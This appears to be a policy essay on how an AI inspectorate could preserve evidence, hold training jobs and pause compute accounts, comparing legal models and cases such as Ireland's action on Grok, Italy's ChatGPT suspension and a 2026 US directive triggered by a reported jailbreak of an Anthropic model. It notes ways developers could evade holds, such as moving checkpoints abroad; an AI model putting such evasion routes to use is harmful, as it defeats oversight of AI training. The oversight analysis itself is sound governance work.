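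The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) records the parties' later agreement to end the continuing duty, with exceptions. The court approved it in October, after the duty had ended on 26 September, about four and a half months after it began. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the newspaper still wanted the company to keep certain data from April to September. In a separate dispute over disclosure, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. A random sample of the chats due for deletion might have met much of the original need. An inspectorate investigating AI training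 should not require a developer to preserve users' conversations unless it suspects that the developer trained on them.

These precedents support a low threshold for preservation, but an AI inspectorate shouldn't preserve everything just because some of them state no minimum. Suppose each of the 3,156 flags in the earlier 1-in-1,000 example involved a cluster with 1,024 chips and one 980-gigabyte checkpoint. Storing all the checkpoints would cost about $62,000 a month, while freezing all the clusters would cost about $155 million a day. Storage is affordable, but it would create thousands of extra copies of valuable models, about 97% of them from developers who had done no undeclared training.

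A lone flag can justify keeping only a few days of logs. Keeping checkpoints and code for 90 days should therefore require reasonable suspicion of an identifiable customer or job. Sealing hardware should require something close to probable cause and a specific fear that the evidence will disappear.

The European Commission began enforcing the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The Commission's implementing regulation for the Act has no equivalent of the retention order it used against X. The regulation does allow urgent interim measures, which might include preservation, but only after the Commission finds a prima facie infringement and a risk of serious damage. A developer that doesn't run a very large platform could therefore delete important evidence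 before the Commission had grounds to order its preservation.

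## Suspending access and pausing accounts

To keep a training run from finishing, an inspectorate has to go beyond a preservation order and suspend access to the chips, job or weights involved. It will often need to pause the customer's account too, because a developer who can't continue a job on one group of chips may restart it on another.

### Suspending access, from one job to every copy of a model

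The narrowest suspension holds a single job. The training software saves a checkpoint, the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to chips) ends the job, and the provider blocks anyone from restarting it. For a hold of several days, this is better than freezing the job in memory, because it frees the chips for other work and a power failure can't destroy the saved state. This is straightforward when the provider runs the scheduler. But some customers rent whole machines and run their own scheduler, so the provider sees only that the machines are busy. It then has to rely on the customer to hold the job, or stop every machine the job might be using.

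A cap slows the job instead of stopping it. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could reduce a customer's computing resources, or slow its access until the right approvals arrive, much as a bank flags a payment for further review. In the earlier example, 1,024 H100s would pass the MIRI draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. If the provider cut the job to 128 chips after 20 days, reaching the ceiling would take about 72 more days instead of nine.

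- In 20 days, the 1,024 chips perform about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which leaves 3 × 10^23 before the ceiling.
- At an eighth of the previous speed, the job would need about 69 more days to reach it, instead of nearly nine.

The inspectorate would gain two months to investigate, and the developer would keep making some progress. But a cap makes little sense if the run is prohibited at any size, for example because of who ordered it.

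The provider can also cap the bandwidth between servers, since chips that train a large model together normally exchange results after every step. Suppose each pair of eight-chip servers holds one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. After each step, every server has to send about 140 gigabytes to the others. With a cap of 25 gigabits a second, this takes about 45 seconds. A whole step took about four seconds before the cap, so training slows to less than a tenth of its normal speed. A developer who expected the cap could partly defeat it with training methods that exchange results only once every few hundred steps.

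Revoking named engineers' credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, stops them from starting jobs or copying files. It doesn't stop a job that is already running, but if that job uses one of the revoked keys to save its checkpoints, it may crash at the next save and lose all its work since the last one. The provider should therefore hold the job before revoking the keys.

The provider isolates a cluster by cutting the cluster's connections to the internet and to other machines. Nobody can then operate the cluster remotely or send weights out of it over the network. But the chips inside can still exchange data with one another, so a training job with all its data on site may continue for weeks. Isolation also affects everyone else who uses the cluster.

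An order against exporting weights can have the widest scope, because it has to cover every copy of the model, including backups in other buildings and drives that people carry. In a common 16-bit format, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, which someone could send over a 10-gigabit connection in under two minutes. A developer could compress them to about 35 gigabytes and still have a usable model. To stop anyone from sending out even the compressed version within ten days, the provider would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 0.3 megabits a second. That is still enough for roughly 10,000 words or parts of words a second, before network overheads, so a chatbot on the same machines could keep answering a fair number of users. The limit has to cover all outgoing traffic, since a provider can't tell encrypted weights from any other encrypted file.

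### What providers can enforce

Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that enforcement against accounts was "highly feasible" because providers control their hardware physically and through software, and already use that control to cut off customers. Providers could not act against particular models unless they could see the customer's code or data, which by design they usually can't inspect. A provider could therefore close an account within minutes but might have no way to obey an order to stop one named model and leave everything else running.

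Holding a job is relatively easy, because the provider can stop its machines without knowing what they are computing. The inspectorate should identify the job by details the provider can check, such as the account, the machine numbers and the start time. An order about a particular model should go to the developer, which has the code. Even a developer may lack precise controls, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when it couldn't exclude foreign users without excluding others.

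Since 2024, detection has improved more than enforcement. The detectors published in 2026 can often recognise training from telemetry, so a provider could now find the likely machines faster and without reading any code. But the detectors only recognise training in general, so they don't help a provider pick out one model when a customer is training several.

American providers and data centres abroad also have stronger legal reasons to learn who their customers are. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient checks its customers rigorously and prevents unauthorised remote access. The wider rule of November 2026 restricts remote access for companies based in China and other listed countries. According to WilmerHale, it covers data-centre operators even if they had no part in importing the chips. An operator that already gives such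 companies "significant" computing power has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue. National Law Review reports that BIS, the US export-control agency, also expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers.

The November rule also allows BIS to notify an individual company by letter that it needs a licence to export specified items to certain recipients. Such a letter could work rather like a targeted suspension, because the company can't export the items until it has the licence. But the letter covers the supply of hardware, not a training job. WilmerHale also considers it unclear whether BIS has the statutory authority to impose every part of the rule.

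### What an account pause should leave running

To pause an account, the provider blocks transfers and sets the account's quota, the maximum it may rent, to the amount in use when the order arrives. The customer can continue existing work but can't expand it.

The pause may still stop a large training run the next time it crashes and has to restart. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures are proportional to the number of chips, a run on 1,024 chips would fail about once every two days. A provider that treats a restart as a new job would probably end the run within a few days. The order should specify whether a restart counts as a new job. If the inspectorate wants the run to stop, it should order a hold and justify it; otherwise, it should allow restarts on the same machines.

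Storage has to continue, because a provider that froze payments and then deleted the customer's files for non-payment would destroy the evidence. Backups and security updates should continue for the same reason. Safety-critical services also need to be able to expand. For instance, a hospital's scheduling system might rent extra machines every Monday morning, which a frozen quota would prevent. The order could let such a service expand up to its highest use in the previous month.

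Unrelated projects should keep their normal access if the provider can separate them. Large customers often divide their accounts into projects with their own budgets and permissions, which makes separation fairly easy. However, a developer could restart a suspended job under an unrelated project's name. To limit this risk, the provider can require a declaration for any job on more than, say, 64 chips. On 64 chips, the rest of the 29-day run would take more than four months.

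The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) included a similar intermediate stage ("KYC" stands for "know your customer"). A provider that couldn't establish a foreign customer's identity would have needed a plan for letting the customer use the account in the meantime, for example with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. Providers could have responded to warning signs by contacting the customer, changing security codes or suspending the account.

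A pause at one provider fails if the customer can move to another. Over a 10-gigabit connection, the customer could copy the 980-gigabyte checkpoint from the earlier example elsewhere in 13 minutes and continue the run there. The first provider's records would show that the job stopped when the inspectorate asked, so the inspectorate might think the pause had worked. Heim and colleagues recommend common reporting standards across providers to catch customers who split their work among them. They also think oversight would have to be international, because developers could otherwise move to countries with weaker rules.

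An effective pause has to bind the developer, its related companies and anyone who acts for them, wherever they rent computing power. The inspectorate should also notify every provider in its jurisdiction that could supply a cluster large enough for the suspected training. These notices may harm an innocent developer's reputation, so they should name the accounts and the restriction but leave out the allegation. Providers abroad are harder to reach, so the main protection against a move to one of them is to block the transfer of checkpoints before the developer learns about the pause.

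### Pause and halt orders in the MIRI draft

Article IV of the MIRI draft contains two powers that look like interim measures. Under the first, the treaty's technical body can order a pause when its monitoring of an approved run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the body considers it safe to continue, and it can apply to a whole class of training runs, so a bad result in one laboratory could stop every other run that uses the same method.

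This power applies to dangerous results, even if the developer followed all the rules. The technical body would usually have good evidence, since it can demand checkpoints during the run and test them. But Scher and colleagues set no evidence threshold beyond the word "worrisome".

Under the second power, a government that discovers a training run above the thresholds must report it to the technical body and halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. The duty begins when the government "discovers" such a run, and Article IV doesn't specify what a government should do when it only suspects one. Interim measures are meant for that situation, so national law would have to fill the gap.

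Neither order has a time limit, which is odd because the draft limits another emergency power. The head of the technical body can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's governing council approves it. The same limit could easily apply to a pause.

The missing time limit matters more because the United States and China could each veto any inspection or any decision of the technical body. On a plain reading, either could cancel a pause that the body had ordered for good reasons. Either could also veto a decision to let a run resume, which would leave a developer halted indefinitely even after inspectors had cleared it. A pause that expired automatically would prevent this indefinite halt, because the run could restart without a new decision.

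### Four legal models

The US proposal of January 2024 comes closest to a power over cloud accounts. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict a foreign customer's accounts with any American provider. The Secretary would have needed "reasonable grounds" to conclude that the customer had a pattern of obtaining or offering American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, such as hacking. The proposal also included a similar power against whole countries. In deciding, the Secretary would have had to consider the customer's legitimate business and whether a less severe measure would be enough.

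The proposal also covered AI training, but it would only have required providers to report within 15 days that a foreign customer was training a large model with potential for malicious cyber use. The Commerce Department does not appear to have adopted any of the proposal. Part of its legal basis remains. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it, but in March 2026 the government renewed the national emergency named in its title (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026).

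American export control already has a working interim measure, the temporary denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in trade that the export regulations cover. Under *§ 766.24 Temporary denials* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ask for an order without first hearing the other side, to prevent an imminent violation. It need not know when the violation would happen. According to BIS, sufficient reason to believe that one is likely is enough. BIS can also extend an order to related persons, which would help against a developer that rents chips through a sister company. It is uncertain whether a denial order could stop a training job, because that depends on the disputed claim that export law covers remote access.

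Financial law provides two further models. In the EU, each country has a financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports of suspicious payments. Directive 2024/1640, which member states have until July 2027 to put into national law, requires that these units be able to suspend a transaction or account they suspect of a link to money laundering or terrorist financing. This keeps the money in place while the unit checks its suspicion. In the United Kingdom, a court can freeze a bank account if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the money in it comes from unlawful conduct or is intended for use in it. An AI law could copy the structure of these laws for accounts with compute providers, which neither law covers.

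| Model | Trigger | Duration | Renewal | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule on cloud accounts (not adopted) | Reasonable grounds to conclude that a foreign customer or country is using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity | Up to 365 days, but providers need not act for the first 180 | Published notice that the measure is still necessary | Notice to two congressional committees; no appeal in the section on special measures |
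| US temporary denial order | An imminent violation of export rules | Up to 180 days | Repeatable, for up to a year at a time in some cases | Appeal to an administrative law judge, then a decision by a senior official |
| EU suspension by a financial intelligence unit | Suspicion of a link to money laundering or terrorist financing | Up to 10 working days for a transaction and 5 for an account, or longer in some countries | Usually a court or prosecutor has to take over | Safeguards such as a court challenge where a country allows longer periods |
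| UK account freezing order | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the money comes from unlawful conduct or is meant for it | Normally up to two years | The court can extend it within that limit | Anyone affected can ask the court to change or cancel it |

The EU model suits a training hold best. It combines a low threshold with a short period to give investigators time to check whether the suspicion is correct. A unit can also act at the request of its counterpart in another EU country. An AI inspectorate would need the same power when a developer moves its training job abroad.

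The British model has the better protections. A judge makes the order and can exempt money the account holder needs to live on or to run a business. If the authorities never take the money permanently, the account holder can claim compensation, but only in exceptional circumstances. Even with these protections, a developer whose chips stood idle for two years would have lost far more than one training run.

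The proposed American rule would have done almost nothing to stop a training run in progress. A developer with 1,024 chips could complete a 29-day run six times before the rule required a provider to act.

### A ten-day hold on day 20

Suppose that a country has adopted the MIRI draft's thresholds and given its inspectorate a power to suspend training jobs. On day 20 of the 29-day run, the inspectorate has the following evidence:

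- a detector has flagged the cluster repeatedly
- the provider's logs show one job running on all 1,024 chips since the first day
- an employee, who contacted the inspectorate before the investigation began, gave the same start date and said that the company had no approval to train the model
- the register of approved runs contains no entry for the developer, and the developer told the provider that it was only running finished models

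This case is corroborated, because the logs and the employee are independent of the detector. A single synchronised job also makes the developer's explanation unlikely. If the job is one training run at 40% utilisation, it has already performed about 70 times the FLOP at which a run needs approval, and it will pass the absolute ceiling in under nine days. On the invented figures used earlier, a ten-day suspension is justified if the probability of prohibited training is above about 9%, and the evidence here probably puts it well above that.

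The order could contain these terms:

- Scope. The provider makes the software save a checkpoint, ends the job and prevents the developer and its related companies from restarting it. Nobody may copy the model's weights or checkpoints out of the provider's storage, except for the investigators' preserved copy. The order names the account, the machines and the job's start time.
- Evidence. The inspectorate states which rule it thinks the developer has broken and summarises its reasons. A judge sees the full evidence, including the employee's name. The developer gets enough detail to answer, but not the name.
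- Exemptions. Storage, backups, security updates and all the developer's other jobs continue. The developer may use the idle chips for work that it declares in advance, while the provider checks the telemetry against the declaration.
- Expiry. The hold ends automatically 240 hours after the job stops. A judge must confirm it within 48 hours of its start, or it ends then.
- Appeal. The developer can ask for a hearing at any time and gets one within two days. The hold continues until the judge decides.

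The appeal has to be much faster than under American export law, which gives an administrative law judge ten working days to recommend a decision and the senior official five more to make it. That is about three weeks, so a ten-day hold would end before the developer learned whether it was lawful.

The conditions for lifting a hold early matter as much as its expiry date, because the inspectorate may establish the facts as soon as the second day. It should lift the hold at once if the developer produces a valid approval or exemption, or if the provider's records and a rerun of sampled work show that the chips were being used for permitted work. If the only remaining dispute is whether the run will exceed the ceiling, the developer could accept the 128-chip cap described above and resume immediately. The inspectorate should not offer that option for a run that never had the approval it needed.

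The direct loss is easy to estimate if the chips stand idle:

- 1,024 chips × 240 hours = 245,760 chip-hours.
- At $2 a chip-hour, the price assumed earlier, the loss is about $490,000. At $4, it is about $980,000.

The range of $2 to $4 is an assumption, because rental prices vary with the provider, contract length and demand. A court should use the price on the developer's invoice. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent for them but still loses their use. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,024 would cost about $32 million. If chips last five years, ten idle days waste about $175,000 of that, in addition to the cost of the building and staff.

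At any rental price, a ten-day hold costs about a third as much as the entire 29-day run. If the developer can use 80% of the idle chip time for other work, the loss at $2 falls to roughly $98,000. This estimate excludes salaries and the cost of releasing a product late, which may be larger. The rental contract might also expire on day 29, leaving the developer with nowhere to finish training the model. The order should therefore require the provider to extend the reservation by the length of the hold, or require the state to pay for equivalent chips elsewhere.

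### Tipping off the suspect

An engineer will notice within minutes that a job has stopped. She may then start deleting files or warn colleagues at a second site the inspectorate hasn't found. A bank has a similar problem when it freezes a launderer's account, since the customer learns about the investigation the next time a payment fails.

The provider can avoid most of the damage by acting in the right order. It should prevent deletion, copy the logs and block outgoing transfers before it stops the job. It should give the developer no advance warning, but explain its reasons as soon as the job has stopped. Temporary denial orders already work this way. In August 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce denied export privileges to EMTRASUR, a Venezuelan cargo airline, without hearing it first, and the order took effect immediately. By contrast, the proposed rule on cloud accounts would have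 required the Secretary to issue an unclassified written decision and given providers 180 days to comply, so a suspect who read the decision could have used those six months to move its work.

These steps don't protect a second site. If investigators have a specific reason to believe one exists, and the known run has more than a week left, they may do better to watch for a few days before stopping anything. Disguising the hold as a technical fault would be a mistake, because customers would suspect the inspectorate whenever a machine failed, and the developer couldn't appeal against an order it didn't know about.

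### Punishment without a finding

Someone who has lost half a million dollars because of a mistaken suspicion has some reason to feel punished. Governments usually reply that an interim measure is meant to prevent harm, not to determine guilt. BIS's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures*, for instance, lists temporary denial orders among protective measures. This classification has some legal value but doesn't reduce the loss.

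The inspectorate can do more by making the hold less like a penalty in practice. It should not announce the developer's name, and a later court should not treat the hold as evidence of guilt. Above all, the state should repay the direct losses of anyone it clears, without the British requirement of exceptional circumstances. If the inspectorate made 100 orders like the one above and half were wrong, compensation at $2 a chip-hour would come to about $25 million. A government that believes such training is dangerous can afford that, and having to pay it would discourage careless orders.

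Compensation only partly answers the objection. A small company might run out of money before the payment arrived, and nobody can calculate what it would have earned by releasing its model two weeks earlier. A short hold protects companies better, so renewal, which would lengthen the hold, is the most serious of these problems.

### Renewal without end

Temporary denial orders show how an interim measure can become effectively permanent. In March 2008, the US government denied the Iranian airline Mahan Airways its export privileges for 180 days. According to BIS, it was still renewing the order in 2024. Covering those 16 years with 180-day orders would take more than 30 of them. The government also repeatedly renewed the EMTRASUR order after its first 180 days.

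In 2024 the government found that Mahan had engaged in a pattern of repeated or continuing apparent violations, and it may be right that the airline would break the rules again if the order lapsed. But apparent violations are unproven, and after 16 years a government should be able to prove some of them or let the order lapse. BIS (2023) instead made renewal easier by allowing extensions of up to one year in certain circumstances, which can halve the number of times anyone has to re-examine the case.

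A requirement to show that renewal is "necessary" is evidently a weak limit, so a training hold needs a fixed maximum. The judge in the example could extend the hold once, for up to ten more days, and only on evidence that investigators obtained after the first order. The repeated detector flags from before day 20 wouldn't count. Once the hold had lasted 20 days in total, the inspectorate would have to make a finding or let the job restart, though it could keep the preservation order and continue investigating.

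A guilty developer could exploit the time limit by withholding its records until the time ran out. The clock should stop while the developer disobeys a court order to produce specific evidence, and resume when it complies. A judge has to decide whether the developer is obstructing the investigation, because otherwise the inspectorate could keep the clock stopped by asking for records that don't exist.

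## Cases in which AI training or access was halted

No authority appears to have imposed a training hold like the one on day 20. The closest real cases come from data-protection regulators, who have stopped companies from training on particular people's data, and from governments that have cut off access to a finished model. None began with a detector or depended on the size of a training run. They are still useful because they show how an order's effect can differ from its wording. In two of them, the company switched off more than the authority had ordered.

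### Ireland: X's posts and Grok

In July 2024, users of the social network X noticed a setting, on by default, that let their public posts be used to train the chatbot Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises X across the EU because the company's European base is in Dublin. The DPC suspected a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to have a valid legal ground for using personal data.

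X didn't deny training Grok on Europeans' posts, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had little to detect. X had introduced an opt-out only after the training began, and the DPC argued that many Europeans had their posts used before they could object. The DPC also said X had refused to stop.

The legal basis was section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which the DPC had never used before. When the DPC sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, it can ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of data. It can't make such an order itself under that section.

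On 8 August 2024, within days of the application, X undertook to suspend its use of personal data in public posts by users in the European Economic Area that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September it made the undertaking permanent and the DPC dropped the case, so the judge did not have to rule. The undertaking covered only the use of that data to train Grok. X did not have to shut down any chips and could go on training Grok on other data. As the DPC described it, the undertaking did not require X to withdraw any model already trained on the posts.

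Halting training by restricting its data has a limited effect, because a model keeps what it has already learned. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for an opinion on the wider problem. In December 2024 the Board concluded that a regulator may even order a developer to erase a model, if that is proportionate. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training on public posts in April 2025, eight months after the training on the disputed posts had stopped.

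### Brazil: Meta's privacy policy

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced a privacy policy in Brazil on 26 June 2024 that allowed it to train generative AI on users' public posts. Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, suspected that this broke the country's data-protection law. Its main evidence was the policy itself. On a preliminary reading, the ANPD thought Meta had relied on the wrong legal ground, explained the change badly, made it too hard to object and failed to protect children's data.

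The ANPD imposed a "preventive measure" on 2 July without hearing Meta first. Brazil's general law on administrative procedure allows such precautionary measures when a risk is imminent. The order suspended the relevant part of the policy and stopped Meta from using personal data for AI training in Brazil, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta failed to comply. Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. The ANPD refused on 10 July but gave the company five more working days to prove that it had complied.

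Meta then suspended generative AI features that it was already offering in Brazil, although the ANPD's order concerned training and didn't require Meta to withdraw them. Meta said it was suspending the features while it discussed the ANPD's questions. It may have been cautious, or it may have wanted Brazilians to notice the order's drawbacks.

The suspension lasted 59 days. The ANPD lifted it on 30 August after Meta agreed to a compliance plan, under which it would notify users, make it easier for them to object and exclude the data of anyone under 18. Meta launched its AI assistant in Brazil that October. The regulator got most of what it wanted without having to prove a breach, so it remains unclear whether its first reading of the law was right.

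### Italy: a service stopped over its training data

Italy's regulator, the Garante, went further in March 2023. It suspected that OpenAI had no legal ground for training ChatGPT on Italians' personal data, and it objected to the lack of an age check. It also had evidence of a leak on 20 March that exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some payment details.

Article 58 of the GDPR lets a regulator temporarily limit or ban the use of personal data. On 30 March the Garante's president used an urgent procedure to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order took effect immediately, before OpenAI had been heard. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. Although the dispute was partly about training, it only stopped a service in one country, and the models OpenAI had already trained continued to run everywhere else.

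The Garante published its conditions for lifting the order on 11 April. OpenAI met enough of them to return on 28 April, after 29 days. It had added clearer privacy information, a way to object to training and a question about the user's age.

The Garante did not issue its final decision until December 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million. The company said this was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. If the annulment stands, the main lasting result of the case will be the changes OpenAI made to restore its service.

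### The American directive to Anthropic

The US order of 12 June 2026 concerned access to two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nobody accused Anthropic of prohibited training or of breaking any export rule. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

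Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructed how the order came about. With the later steps added, the sequence was:

- 9 June: Anthropic releases both models.
- 11 June, evening: Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tells officials that it has found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies contact officials that night or the next morning.
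- 12 June, 1 p.m.: officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.
- 12 June, 5:21 p.m.: the Commerce Department's directive arrives. By about 10 p.m., Fable's users have lost access.
- 26 June: the department allows selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June: the department lifts the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returns the next day.

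Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand. A source close to the company told Axios that officials did not object, and Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a similar source saying they approved it. Neither account explains why the model was acceptable on Tuesday but a national-security threat by Friday, apart from Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block.

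### What the government knew

According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter based the order on a different concern, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. But a jailbreak by Amazon's researchers is not evidence that a foreign intelligence service had used one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also notes that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

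The government may have had other evidence. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the report rests on a single source.

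The two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's findings were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that the technique had turned up a few known, minor vulnerabilities and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Eighteen days later, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, but that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

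Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in getting its product back. The only named outsider to have commented after reading the report was Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents, and that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic gave her the report, but her assessment still has some value as evidence.

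David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the fullest defence of the order. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. He said the government wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the problem. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

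This last argument is better than it may look, because the safeguards were all that separated Fable's public users from Mythos's abilities. If a tester gets through them and asks for something easy, a weaker model can match the result, but that doesn't show what the tester could have got by asking for something hard. Anthropic answered that the technique opened up only routine defensive work and exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. An independent laboratory could probably have settled this in a few days by trying the technique on harder tasks. The Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the safeguards only after the order, when a test was much less useful. According to Anthropic, the centre found them extraordinarily strong.

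### The legal basis and its critics

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence in certain countries.

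Letters of the second kind are common in the chip trade. They take effect at once and the government doesn't publish them, so a company can face new restrictions without any public rulemaking. Their threshold is also low, because an "unacceptable risk" is a prediction about what someone else will do, and the recipient needn't have done anything wrong. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the breadth of this letter as unprecedented. The regulation concerns military intelligence in a few countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadians, Anthropic's foreign staff and people living in the United States on work visas.

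It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software does not. Under the export rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable sees the answer but not the weights or the code.

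The government could reply that access gradually gives away the technology, because a rival can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

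Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework at least facially plausible. He suggests that a dangerous answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build or use a cyberweapon. But this would justify controls only on those answers, and the letter covered the whole model. He accepts that banning all foreign access would also require arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The legal case therefore depended on the same disputed facts as the security case.

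No court ruled on the order, which lasted 18 days; orders that short usually end before a judge can rule. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the department's powers. It dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying that the department had acted "without warning, without evidence, and without process". This is one side's account, which the government never had to answer in court.

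A separate dispute made the government's motives harder to judge. In February and March 2026, it had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The judge called the record behind those actions "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. None of this proves that the June order was retaliation, but an independent body would have faced much less suspicion of retaliating.

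### How the order ended

The directive applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The directive didn't specify the conditions for lifting it, although Sacks said publicly that a fix would be enough.

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department for the missing information. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains twelve questions, including what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access. An inspectorate could use most of them as a checklist before signing an order.

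Customers' losses were mounting by then. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and that many companies with access had been using it to find flaws in software before attackers did. More than a hundred executives (Reuters counted over 80) signed a letter asking for the ban to end. If they were right, the order created a security risk by taking a defensive tool away from the people it was supposed to protect.

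Access returned in two stages. A letter of 26 June allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted for four more days.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise Amazon's technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless programming requests. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, Lutnick's letter of 30 June also recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious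 activity.

The settlement may have made Fable safer, but it set no standard that another developer could follow. In August, the Center for Data Innovation complained in *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) that nobody had published what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. It warned that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if openness leads to a recall. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, making a similar point. An AI inspectorate should take this concern seriously, because it would depend on developers to volunteer much of its evidence.

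### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The directive did not bar Americans from using either model, but they lost access because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. OpenAI could block only users in Italy in 2023 because internet addresses show roughly where users are, but they don't show nationality.

Some critics doubt that the government was surprised. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model off the market for everyone and knew that Anthropic could obey only by withdrawing it. The 1 p.m. phone call supports this, since officials had by then demanded that both models come down completely. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* gives a milder explanation, that the order focused on foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.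 On either account, the episode is weak evidence that officials misjudged how far their order would reach.

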